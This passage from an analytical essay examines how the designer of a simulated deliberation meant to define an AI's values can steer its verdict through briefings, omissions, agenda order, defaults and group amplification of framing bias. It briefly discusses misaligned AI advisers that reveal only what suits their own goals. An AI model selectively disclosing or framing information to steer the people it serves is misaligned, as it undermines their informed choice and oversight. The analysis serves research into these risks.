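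Kamenica and Gentzkow also take the reader's starting beliefs and stakes as given. The designer of a simulated deliberation controls both to some extent. He can raise p by deciding what the deliberators know at the outset, and he can lower the t at which they will agree to something else by choosing a default outcome that they dread. The bound limits what he can achieve with the briefing once he has settled everything else.

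The limit on this steering holds even without a law that forces the writer to report everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences and starting beliefs. A prosecutor who could shade his findings would do no better, because a rational judge would know that he could. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives an example in which a central bank's report persuades a firm less when the firm cannot take it at face value.

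### Leaving things out

The prosecutor benefits from deciding in advance what to find out. A writer who already knows the facts is in a weaker position, even if she may omit anything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why. A seller knows how many apples are in a box. Buyers know that he knows, and they can see that the box holds no more than 100. He may be vague or say nothing, but he may not lie. If he says that there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so he does best to state the true number.

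Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. The buyer assumes that anything he conceals is unfavourable, so he discloses everything relevant to her decision.

The same should happen with a briefing if the deliberators know enough about its writer. Suppose they know that she wants the higher weight for future people and that she has an estimate of how much people alive today would lose as a result. If the briefing omits the estimate, they should assume the loss is as large as possible, so she gains nothing by omitting it. A writer can therefore gain more by stopping research early, as the prosecutor does, than by completing it and hiding the result.

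Silence hurts a writer's case less when readers can't tell whether she has anything to hide. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect concealment. If a deliberator can't detect it, the writer can benefit from hiding evidence. For example, say he thinks a view is 60 percent likely to be right and will adopt it at 50 percent or more. There is a one-in-five chance that the writer, who favours the view, has found proof one way or the other. In 100 such cases, she has proof in favour in 12, which she prints, and proof against in 8, which she hides. In the other 80 she has found nothing, and the view is right in 48 of those. The deliberator therefore sees no proof in 88 cases, and because the view is right in 48 of them, or 55 percent, he adopts it. The writer gets her verdict every time, including the 8 cases where she knows that the view is wrong. If she had more than a one-in-three chance of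 having proof, her silence would lower his estimate below 50 percent, and he would reject the view.

Readers also have to know which verdict the writer favors to work out which missing facts would have hurt her case. A buyer can assume that a seller wants a higher price, but a deliberator may not know what the writer wants.

Grossman's argument requires statements that somebody can check. A buyer can weigh a diamond and return it if it is lighter than the seller promised. It's hard to verify a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers, partly because it's unclear what "best" means. Much of what a writer might want to say about values is similarly hard to verify. Even when a briefing contains only plain facts, deliberators in a sealed simulation can't return it if it's faulty, so somebody has to check it before they start, and they have to trust that person.

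A page limit gives the writer another way to steer the reader. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium (a situation in which neither has a reason to act differently) where the salesman always reports the most favourable pieces that fit. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest piece she has seen, but she never learns how much worse they are. A forty-page limit would put the company's deliberators in the same position, even though they have a thousand years to read.

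### Looking things up

Because the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly at her threshold, a little more evidence can lead her to acquit. Suppose she also runs her own test, which is right 60 percent of the time. The prosecutor's evidence points to guilt for 60 defendants in 100, half of them innocent. Her test points to innocence for 30 of those 60, and she acquits them, so the conviction rate falls from 60 percent to 30.

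A prosecutor who knows about the test can recover some of the loss. He designs an investigation that implicates 20 innocent defendants instead of 30, so that his reports are strong enough for the judge to convict even when her own test disagrees. She then convicts 50 percent of the defendants. If her test were perfect, she would convict 30 percent whatever he did.

How much simulated deliberators can look up depends on the design. Christiano's H might recover facts about the real world by simulating worlds like it. If the environment holds only what the designer put there, the library only gives the deliberators more of the designer's selection. They can check calculations and arguments, and compare the briefing with their memories. If they remember life up to January 2026, they should be suspicious if the briefing omits a fact that was famous by then. Their memories won't help them notice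 that it omits a later discovery or the company's private estimates.

In the company's rival draft, the deliberators believe they are at a long retreat, so they would probably take the library for an ordinary one. If it contained no books against some view, they might conclude that few people had found objections to that view. Even if every book was accurate, the bound would not protect them, because they would be wrong about how the books were chosen.

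### Rival writers

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney to the trial. Each lawyer chooses an investigation, and the judge learns the results of both, so a lawyer can add to what the judge knows but can't take anything away. If the prosecutor used the investigation that gets 60 percent of defendants convicted, the defence would order tests to clear the innocent ones. If neither lawyer investigated, the prosecutor would start. In the only equilibrium, the judge learns the truth and convicts 30 percent of defendants.

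This works because the lawyers want opposite things. Gentzkow and Kamenica then change the case so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the only doubt is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. Both lawyers want to keep terrorist organizations from learning about the CIA's methods. In some equilibria, the judge now never learns the truth. If the lawyers care moderately about secrecy, for instance, she may end up either 25 or 75 percent sure that the confession was legal, and neither lawyer will tell her more. The two employees drafting materials for the hypothetical company might likewise disagree about future people but both leave out facts that embarrass their employer.

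The result for opposed lawyers also requires that each can investigate anything at no cost, and that the judge can absorb everything they produce. Otherwise one lawyer could hide the other's evidence among useless documents. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds, in a more general model, that competition can increase or decrease how much senders reveal, depending on what information each can provide. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable facts is costly, senders may disclose less because others are disclosing more, so an additional sender can leave the reader worse off. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender discloses information about the quality of their own proposal. Senders disclose more as their number grows, but they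 disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders. So two opposed briefings can easily omit things that a complete one would contain.

A designer might also ask several AI models to write rival briefings. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends the persuasion model to conversations between a person and several AI advisers, none of which has to share the person's goals. If the person's goals are close to some weighted average of the advisers' goals, competition can serve the person about as well as a single perfectly aligned adviser would. An adviser that gives too much weight to future people and one that gives too much weight to present poverty could together satisfy this condition for somebody in between. But if all the advisers share a bias, every weighted average of their goals will have it too. And a designer who runs the deliberation because he doesn't know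 people's values can't easily check whether those values lie between the advisers' values.

A person with only one adviser, and a misaligned one, can't benefit from competition between advisers. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) examines how much that person can still gain from what the adviser finds it useful to reveal. The judge who heard only from the prosecutor, for example, gained nothing.

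### When no hidden fact settles the matter

Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have factual answers, as questions about a defendant's guilt or the number of apples in a box do. If a question is purely about what to value, and no fact the deliberators could discover would settle it, several assumptions behind these results fail.

The bound depends on the rule that a reader's possible later beliefs average out to her present one, and that rule applies only to beliefs. A vivid account of one future child's life might make a deliberator care more about future people without changing her beliefs about anything else. Bayes's rule does not require a matching chance that the account makes her care less. It might move every reader the same way, and a writer who knew this could get the verdict she wanted every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model excludes such cases, because Sender can change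 what Receiver believes but not what she wants.

The model also handles arguments poorly. An ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from her beliefs, so she learns nothing from an argument that contains no new facts. People do learn from such arguments, so the theorem doesn't limit how far a well-chosen one can move them.

Unravelling has a similar problem. Buyers know that more apples are better, but there is no agreed ranking of reasons for caring about future people, so a reader can't infer the worst from a missing reason. But she can often think of the missing reason herself, which she can't do with a missing measurement. Twelve people with different views, deliberating for a thousand years, would probably think of most of the arguments a briefing left out. So a writer can probably steer readers less by omitting an argument than by omitting a fact. Rival writers could help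 by supplying arguments sooner, but their competition can't reveal the truth on a pure question of value, because there isn't one.

Most real questions about values also have factual parts. A deliberator can have ordinary beliefs about how many people will live in the next thousand years and what it would cost to protect them, and the bound applies to those beliefs.

The bound may not extend to the rest, even if we treat the deliberator's own considered judgment as the hidden fact. She might think it 30 percent likely that, after ideal reflection, she would give future people the same weight as living ones. A briefing could then be evidence about what she would conclude, and the bound would hold as long as the briefing did not affect that conclusion. But in a value-defining deliberation, the briefing is part of the process that produces the conclusion, so changing the briefing may change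 the fact she is trying to discover.

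## How much do the list of options and their order decide?

A designer can also change how the deliberators' opinions combine into a verdict without changing the opinions themselves. Agenda-setting power is the influence someone gains over a decision by choosing the question, the options, their order or the default. Most of the theory concerns committees that vote, so it applies most directly to deliberations with several participants.

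### A majority that goes in a circle

In the rival draft for the hypothetical company, the deliberators may give future people a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose three of them rank these weights as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Chloe thinks that future people either count or don't, so she likes the half weight least. Ana and Chloe prefer 1 to 0.5, Ana and Ben prefer 0.5 to 0, and Ben and Chloe prefer 0 to 1. Each weight therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

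If the opening materials have the three vote between two weights and then between the winner and the third weight, the order in which the weights are compared determines the verdict.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 against 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 against 1 | 1 |
| 0 against 1 | 0 | 0 against 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 against 0.5 | 1 | 1 against 0 | 0 |

The weight that enters last always wins, so a writer who knows the three rankings can get any verdict she wants by choosing the order, without changing anyone's mind. The sensitivity to a change between any two of these orders is 1.

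Such a cycle occurs only when people disagree in a particular way. Three people can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. If each person ranked the options at random, the chance of a cycle would be one in 18, but it would rise with more options.

The company's rule that nine of the twelve must agree makes cycles harder to create, and requiring unanimity would rule them out. Each of the twelve must oppose at least one step of a cycle, because anyone who supported every step would prefer an option to itself. If every step passes with at least nine votes, at most three people oppose each one, so the cycle needs at least four steps. Three permitted weights are too few for that, but the first draft allows any number from 0 to 1, so a cycle is possible.

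### The flying club

In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control on a real group, a large flying club they belonged to that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. The members held strong and conflicting opinions and were to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda. In a 1977 article, they reported that they had designed it to produce the fleet they wanted, and that the club chose that fleet.

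With hundreds of options, a group can't vote on every pair. It can instead vote on a series of questions that each eliminate many options, such as whether to buy any large planes. Whoever designs the agenda then has to predict how people choose between groups of options. In Plott and Levine's model, some people vote for the group that contains their favourite option, some vote against the group that contains their least favourite, and some vote for the group that is better on average.

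The difference can decide the outcome. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must first vote on whether future people should count at all, and vote on how much only if the answer is yes. Ana votes yes and Chloe votes no. Ben's favourite weight is 0.5 and his least favourite is 1, and both are possible only if the answer is yes. If he votes yes to get 0.5, 1 beats 0.5 in the second vote and he gets his last choice. If he votes no to avoid 1, the weight is 0.

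One meeting cannot show what the club would have done under another agenda. Laboratory committees are more informative because an experimenter can give people known preferences by paying them different amounts for different outcomes. Plott and Levine concluded from their research that controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances whose limits they did not yet know.

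How much the list of options and their order decide depends partly on whether any option is stable. An option is in the core if no group with the power to replace it would agree to do so. In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) ran committees under simple majority rule and under closed rules, which restrict amendments, and the core predicted the choices fairly well in every case. This suggests that committees do not simply drift when a stable option exists, but procedure can still matter because it can change which groups have the power to replace an option.

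### From any option to any other

Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that majority voting can end at almost any option when a question has more than one dimension. Feld, Grofman and Miller explain the theorem in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989). The options are points in a space with at least two dimensions, and every voter prefers whichever option is nearer to their ideal point. There is almost never a stable option, meaning one that no other option beats in a majority vote. Without one, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other.

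To exploit this, the person who sets the agenda must know all the voters' preferences and be free to propose as many options as needed. The voters must also choose sincerely between the two options at each stage, even when they barely prefer one to the other.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) weakens the assumption about preferences, requiring that they be continuous and that no two people's coincide even over a small region. An agenda can then lead to virtually any option, including one that everybody likes less than the same alternative.

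For example, suppose three deliberators must decide how an AI will spend $99 million. One cares only about present poverty, one only about future people and one only about animals. They start from an equal split and vote on a series of proposed replacements.

| Proposal, in $ million | Poverty | Future people | Animals | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
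| First | 50 | 49 | 0 | Poverty, future people |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 39 | Poverty, animals |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 98 | Future people, animals |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 0 | Poverty, future people |

Every proposal gives two of the three deliberators more than they had. An agenda setter who cares about animals can stop after the third vote, when nearly all the money goes to animals. If there is a fourth vote, it leaves $96 million unspent and all three causes with far less than they started with.

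Feld and colleagues show that extreme results usually take much more work than this. They picture the voters' ideal points on a map. A median line has no more than half of these points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, that point beats every other. When they don't, the smallest circle that touches all of them, which political scientists call the yolk, marks the centre of opinion.

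If the yolk has radius r, one vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from its centre, and k votes at most 2kr. For three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 miles from the centre, r is 1 mile. To move the outcome from the centre to a point 20 miles away, the setter would need at least ten votes, and each proposal would have to be far across the map from the one before. Moving the outcome to any point closer to the centre never takes more than two votes. Requiring proposals to be close to the current option makes it even harder to move the outcome outwards. If each proposal must be within 6 miles of the current option, an outcome already 10 miles from the centre can move only about 0.6 miles further out in one vote, compared with 2 miles without the rule.

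Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion, especially when there are many voters. An agenda setter will therefore find it much easier to reach a moderate goal than an extreme one. Long agendas are impractical in a legislature, but a simulated group with a thousand years to deliberate could hold thousands of votes.

### Choosing the default outcome

An agenda with only one proposal can also be powerful. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official who wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a budget to the voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a default budget applies.

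Suppose the deciding voter wants a budget of 50 and dislikes overshooting that figure as much as undershooting it by the same amount. If the default is 20, which is 30 below her ideal, she will accept anything up to 30 above her ideal, so the official can get a budget of 80.

| Default budget | Highest budget she will accept |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 |

The worse the default is for her, the more the official gains. Only the official can make proposals here. If others could, somebody could offer 50 and win. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a town with three voters and an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending the voters approve for a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so expensive that all three would prefer a cheaper one. The model also suggests that reviewing public spending from a baseline of zero,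 which is supposed to restrain agencies, may help them get larger budgets.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the default, but the designer of a simulated deliberation can choose both the default and the permitted answers. If the deliberators may only accept or reject a single charter for the AI, the designer can get them to accept one they dislike by making the result of rejection worse.

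The default can strongly affect the outcome even when the deliberators may propose any answer. Suppose four of the company's twelve deliberators think the right weight for future people is 0.2, four think it is 0.5 and four think it is 0.8, and each prefers weights closer to their own.

In the first draft, the weight is 1 if nine people cannot agree. The four who favour 0.8 are only 0.2 away from that default, so they will reject anything below 0.6. The other eight can't reach nine votes without them, so any agreement must lie between 0.6 and 1. In the rival draft, the default is 0. The four who favour 0.2 can then block anything above 0.4, so any agreement must lie between 0 and 0.4. The same people with the same opinions will therefore reach a high weight under one default and a low weight under the other, however freely they exchange proposals.

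This power comes from combining the default with the nine-vote rule. If seven votes were enough, the eight people on either side of a veto group could pass 0.5 without its help. Requiring broad agreement protects a minority only if that minority likes the default.

A single deliberator who can write any answer can avoid a bad default by writing the answer she thinks best. In QACI, for example, all actions may score zero if the imaginary user never provides a valid scoring function. This gives her a reason to provide one, but not to prefer one function over another, unless she doubts that she can finish a good one. She might then submit a mediocre function to be safe.

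### Voting on reasons or on the result

A designer can also choose whether the deliberators vote on a conclusion or on the reasons for it. In a standard example from legal theory, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. He owes them if there was a valid contract and he did something it forbade.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he do what it forbade? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
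| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But the defendant must pay if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, and owes nothing if it votes directly on the conclusion.

A designer might similarly ask whether a dam would harm future people, and whether that harm would be serious enough to forbid building it. A majority could answer yes to each question even though most deliberators think the AI should build the dam. Voting on the two questions separately gives the verdict a coherent set of reasons, while voting directly on whether to build the dam follows the majority's view of what to do. Neither procedure is obviously wrong, so a designer could pick the one that suits him and defend the choice in good faith.

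Dietrich (2013) explains in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* that the person who sets the agenda can sometimes reverse a group's judgment by changing which propositions it considers. Two conditions are central to preventing this. The first, independence, is that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what its members think of that proposition. The second is that the group respects any consensus among its members, even an implicit one. For example, the three judges implicitly agree that at least one of the two premises is true, because each judge's views imply it, although no one asked them about it.

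Dietrich (2016) proves that, for almost all agendas, a procedure can satisfy both conditions only if it is a dictatorship, where the group's judgments always copy those of one fixed member. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) point out that the judges' problem also arises under rules other than majority voting. A better voting rule may reduce the problem, but the designer cannot expect one that satisfies both conditions and still gives everyone a say.

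### Voters who look ahead

So far the deliberators have voted sincerely at each stage. If they know the whole agenda and one another's preferences, they may do better by looking ahead. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote first between 1 and 0.5, then between the winner and 0. Ana can see that 1 would lose the second vote to 0, her last choice. So she votes for 0.5 in the first round, which wins and then beats 0, and a writer who chose this order to get 0 doesn't get it.

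A writer who expects the three voters to look ahead can still make any weight win by choosing a different order. If 1 enters last, far-sighted voters end up with 0, and if 0.5 enters last, they end up with 1.

Looking ahead is more useful when some options are clearly worse than others. Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, found that when everybody votes strategically under majority rule, the way an agenda is constructed constrains the outcome. One option covers another, roughly, if it beats that option and everything that option beats. As Feld and colleagues report, Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that with strategic voters and an agenda fixed in advance, the agenda setter can't get any outcome that the starting point covers.

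In the division of $99 million, the equal split covers the last proposal, which gave the three causes 1, 2 and 0, because all three deliberators prefer the equal split. Strategic voters would therefore never end up with that proposal. But the equal split doesn't cover the proposal that gives $98 million to animals, and the setter can still get that one in two votes. He first puts it against the equal split and announces that the winner will face the division of 60, 0 and 39. The deliberators can see that the equal split would lose the second vote, so they are really choosing between $98 million for animals and the division of 60, 0 and 39. Two of the three prefer the $98 million for animals. Strategic voting therefore protects this group from a result that is bad for everyone, but the setter can still get a lopsided one.

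With more voters, the protection is usually stronger. Feld and colleagues calculate that under a fixed agenda and strategic voting, the outcome can be at most 4r further from the centre of the yolk than the starting point, however long the agenda is. If the starting point must also enter the voting last, the limit is 2r. These limits are relevant to a simulated deliberation because its designer writes the agenda before it begins. Deliberators who can read the whole agenda can look ahead and vote strategically. But the designer could have the simulation reveal one proposal at a time, which would leave them little choice but to vote sincerely.

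Other papers disagree about how much strategic voting limits the agenda's influence. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that earlier results assumed a special kind of agenda, in which each vote compares two options and eliminates one. Committees and the US Congress often use other kinds. When all the common kinds are considered, the agenda has more influence, even if everyone votes strategically. But McKelvey's 1986 paper, *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice*, shows that three quite different procedures all lead to options that no other option covers: competition between two candidates in a large electorate, cooperation in a small committee, and strategic voting in a legislature where the agenda emerges from the process itself. The outcome may therefore not depend much on which of these procedures a group uses. However, none of them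 has a single outsider who writes the agenda, and a simulated deliberation may have one.

### Are cycles common?

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie argued that majority cycles are rare in real politics. He re-examined historical decisions that political scientists, above all William Riker, had attributed to cycles and manipulation, and concluded that almost all of these explanations relied on mistaken guesses about people's preferences. If cycles are that rare, the order of the votes will seldom change the outcome.

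The deliberators' rankings will probably produce fewer cycles than random rankings would. If all the deliberators place the options along the same line, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, their preferences are single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the person in the middle then beats every other option. Ana and Ben have single-peaked preferences along the line from 0 to 1. Chloe doesn't, because she ranks both ends above the middle. If she comes to think that half weight is better than full weight, her ranking becomes 0, 0.5, 1. The cycle then disappears, and 0.5 wins whatever the order.

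Discussion seems to have this effect on real people. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue and answer the survey again. Participants' preferences moved closer to being single-peaked as they came to share a view of what they were disagreeing about. They did not generally agree more at the end, so growing agreement does not explain the change. The change was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

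This is strong evidence that a long deliberation would reduce the power of ordering, but deliberation may also increase the power of whoever describes the issue. The cycle between Ana, Ben and Chloe disappears if any one of them swaps their second and third choices. If Chloe swaps, 0.5 wins; if Ana does, 0 wins; and if Ben does, 1 wins. In each case, the three rankings fit a single line, and the option in the middle of that line wins. Most people would put three numbers in numerical order, but three charters for an AI could be arranged from cautious to bold or from equal to unequal, with a different charter in the middle. A briefing that presents the choice in one of these ways may determine which compromise the deliberators find natural.

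The list of permitted answers would matter even if cycles never occurred. Once Chloe has changed her mind, 0.5 beats both other weights, but a designer can prevent that result by leaving 0.5 off the list. The deliberators would then choose 0 over 1 by two votes to one.

### One deliberator with several criteria

Christiano's proposal begins with one person, who may never need to vote with anyone. If she ranks the options consistently, she will choose her favourite whatever order she considers them in. Her choice can change only if her favourite is left off the list.

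But people often judge options by several criteria that conflict. If a deliberator judges the three weights by fairness, cost and simplicity, these criteria might rank them as Ana, Ben and Chloe do. If she then prefers whichever option is better on more criteria, her preferences will form the same cycle, and her answer will depend on which pair she considers first.

Butler and Blavatskyy describe a version of this problem for choices under risk. Suppose each of three policies has three equally likely results, in thousands of lives saved: 2, 4 or 9 for the first policy; 1, 6 or 8 for the second; and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first policy has a 5/9 probability of saving more lives than the second. The second has the same advantage over the third, and the third has it over the first. Someone who always prefers the policy that will probably do better therefore has no best choice.

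She can escape by asking *how much* better each policy does. All three save 5,000 lives on average, so by that standard they are equally good. Such comparisons are easier for one person than for a committee, because she doesn't have to compare the strength of her preferences with other people's. A deliberator with plenty of time would probably notice that she was going in circles and look for a way to weigh her criteria against one another. The opening materials could still influence her if they suggested the weights.

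Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, give another reason to think the problem is limited. They suppose that a person has several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, which decide every choice by majority vote. Her preferences can then form a cycle, but only within limits. Her choices have a centre, surrounded by a small circle like the yolk, and an option must lose to any other that is closer to the centre by more than the width of this circle. They compare this with tennis rankings, where nobody expects the top player to beat the fiftieth, the fiftieth to beat someone ranked far lower, and that person to beat the top player. If this model is right, and her perspectives don't diverge too much, order can decide between options she finds almost equally good but can't make her choose a terrible one.

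A person can judge two options to be almost equally good even when they would lead to very different worlds. For example, she might find it very hard to choose between a future with many people and one with fewer but happier people, and the order in which she considered them might decide which one she chose.

### When deliberators can add options

The designer has less power if the deliberators can propose answers she left out. Under majority rule, the voter who would have accepted a budget of 80 no longer has to, because somebody can propose 50. The company's deliberators could add the view that a person's weight should depend on whether that person will exist regardless of what the AI does. The three judges could decide whether to vote on the premises or the conclusion, although they might also disagree about which to choose.

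Adding options doesn't remove the default's power when agreement requires nine of twelve votes. It also may not end a cycle. Ana, Ben and Chloe might think of a fourth arrangement that beats all three weights, but if the arrangements differ in two or more ways, another will probably beat that one. As long as anyone may reopen the question, two of the three will always have a reason to do so.

The opening materials therefore need a rule for when voting ends. If it ends on a fixed date, whoever makes the last proposal has the advantage the writer had. If the verdict must be an option that no majority wants to replace, the three may never reach one, in which case the default outcome takes effect.

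## Does group discussion cancel a slanted start or amplify it?

A slanted question tends to push its readers the same way, so a designer can't count on a hundred deliberators to cancel the slant, and a majority vote can amplify it. Errors cancel in a large group when they push different people in different directions.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose each member of a group has a 45 percent chance of voting yes under one wording of a question and a 55 percent chance under another. The members vote independently, and the majority's answer becomes the verdict.

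| Members | Chance of a yes verdict, first wording | Chance of a yes verdict, second wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 10 |
| 3 | 42.5% | 57.5% | 15 |
| 11 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 26.6 |
| 101 | 15.6% | 84.4% | 68.8 |

Sensitivity to the wording is 0.1 with one deliberator and almost 0.7 with 101. In a large group, the share of yes votes is usually close to 45 or 55 percent, depending on the wording, so the side with a slight advantage usually wins. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) gives the example of the 1992 US presidential election, in which Bill Clinton's 6-point lead among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college.

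The same arithmetic is the usual argument for trusting groups. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and they vote independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If a slant lowers each member's chance of being right from just above half to just below it, that majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002) point out in *Propagation of Individual Bias through Group Judgment* that then-recent generalizations of the theorem treat each member as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which real people are not.

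Majority voting can also hide a slant. If each member has a 5 percent chance of voting yes under one wording and a 15 percent chance under the other, a group of 11 almost never votes yes under the first and does so about 0.3 percent of the time under the second. The wording changes an individual's chance of voting yes by 10 percentage points but the group's by only about 0.3. Majority voting therefore amplifies a slant on questions that divide people and suppresses it on questions where nearly everyone agrees, which hardly need a long deliberation.

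The hypothetical company requires nine votes out of twelve, which changes the result. If its deliberators voted immediately, the chance of nine yes votes would be about 4 percent under the first wording and 13 percent under the second, and the chances of nine no votes would be the reverse. This hardly amplifies the slant, but in five cases out of six neither side would get nine votes, and the default outcome would take effect. To avoid the default, the twelve have to talk until some change their minds.

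### Copies of one person

Christiano's H might make emulations of himself for company, and a designer could similarly fill a panel with copies of one simulated person. If the copies start in the same state and read the same text, they will all give the same answer, so 101 votes are equivalent to one, and the verdict is as sensitive to wording as that person is. The copies avoid the amplification in the table, but they can't correct one another, because any mistake in reading the text is one they all make.

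The designer could make the copies differ slightly by giving each one different random numbers. The effect depends on what the 45 percent means. If it describes someone who wavers, so that each copy might go either way, the copies vote like independent people and the majority amplifies the slant. If it describes the designer's uncertainty about someone with a firm opinion, the copies will still agree. In either case, adding more copies doesn't reduce the effect of the wording, because they have all read the same wording. The same problem can arise in groups of language models whose members all run on the same model.

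A panel of people with different memories and convictions is more likely to include somebody who notices what is wrong with the question. But they may still share a slant. In the disease problem, for example, people from many places and backgrounds shifted in the same direction.

### How a group gets from opinions to a verdict

Kerr and colleagues analyse group decisions with a model that James Davis published in 1973. It separates the opinions members hold before they talk from the process that turns those opinions into a verdict. The process covers everything in between, including persuasion, conformity and compromise. The table applies four possible processes to a group of 11 whose members each have a 45 percent chance of favouring yes under one wording and a 55 percent chance under the other.

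| How the group decides | First wording | Second wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | 36.7% | 63.3% | 26.6 |
| The view of one randomly chosen member wins | 45% | 55% | 10 |
| Every view with at least one supporter is equally likely to win | 49.9% | 50.1% | 0.1 |
| One supporter of yes is enough to convince everybody | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.1 |

A group might follow the third process if its members care more about harmony than about the question. The wording then has almost no effect, but only because the verdict is close to a coin toss. In the fourth process, the group accepts a good argument however few members believed its conclusion at first. Groups solving simple mathematics problems often work this way, since one person with the solution can demonstrate it to the others.

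The psychologist Patrick Laughlin listed the conditions for such a demonstration. The members must share a standard for judging answers, have enough information to find the right one, and be able to recognize it when someone presents it. The person who has found it must also be able and willing to explain it. Political, ethical and aesthetic questions usually don't meet these conditions, and groups tend to follow their majority on such questions. A deliberation about what an AI should value will therefore often belong in the first row of the table.

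A shared standard can also be mistaken. In experiments from 1990, Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins gave people problems that invite the conjunction error, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They then had the same people discuss such problems in groups of four. When three of the four had avoided the error on their own, the group still made it 58 percent of the time, so a minority could prevail, evidently because the wrong answer sounded right. When all four had made the error, the group avoided it only 10 percent of the time.

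This gives some hope that simulated deliberators could correct for slanted wording. If they all accept that their answer shouldn't depend on whether a text says "saved" or "die", the first to notice such a dependence can persuade the others by pointing it out. Showing that a briefing emphasizes the wrong considerations is much harder, because the deliberators may disagree about which ones matter.

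### Does talk change the odds?

Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared the same bias in individuals and groups. The studies covered 15 biases, seven of which had only one study each. Discussion increased bias more often than it reduced it or left it unchanged, but no result predominated. One study found a larger framing effect in groups than in individuals, and another found a smaller one.

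Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009) later tested the effect of wording on two kinds of choice. Wording affected groups and individuals similarly when the choice involved risk. But when people decided how much it was worth to receive something sooner or later, wording shifted individuals one way and groups whose members hadn't considered the problem beforehand the other way. A writer who tested her wording only on individuals could therefore push a group in the opposite direction from the one she intended.

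An experiment by McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) suggests one way discussion can amplify a slanted start. Groups of three chose between a safe option and a gamble, with outcomes described as either gains or losses. Kerr and colleagues examined the groups whose members initially disagreed. Under the gain wording, one member who preferred the safe option won over two who preferred the gamble in five of six groups. Under the loss wording, one member who preferred the gamble won over two who preferred the safe option in six of eight groups. The wording seems to have affected which arguments persuaded people, as well as their initial preferences. The samples are small, and the difference could be due to chance. It also didn't appear in groups that communicated by computer, perhaps because members found it harder to argue their case.

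If this effect is real, measuring how a draft changes people's first opinions will capture only part of its influence on the verdict. Two drafts could produce the same initial split but help different sides in the discussion.

### Juries

A jury resembles a value-defining deliberation in that somebody else decides what question it must answer, what evidence it may hear and which verdicts it may return. Researchers can run mock trials with one detail changed, and the law defines which details should not affect the verdict.

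MacCoun (1990) varied the defendant's looks. Being unattractive raised the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual jurors and by 18 among juries of four. Majority rule produces this kind of amplification, but the discussions may also have contributed. Juries that began split two to two acquitted the attractive defendant in all four cases, but the unattractive one in only three of ten.

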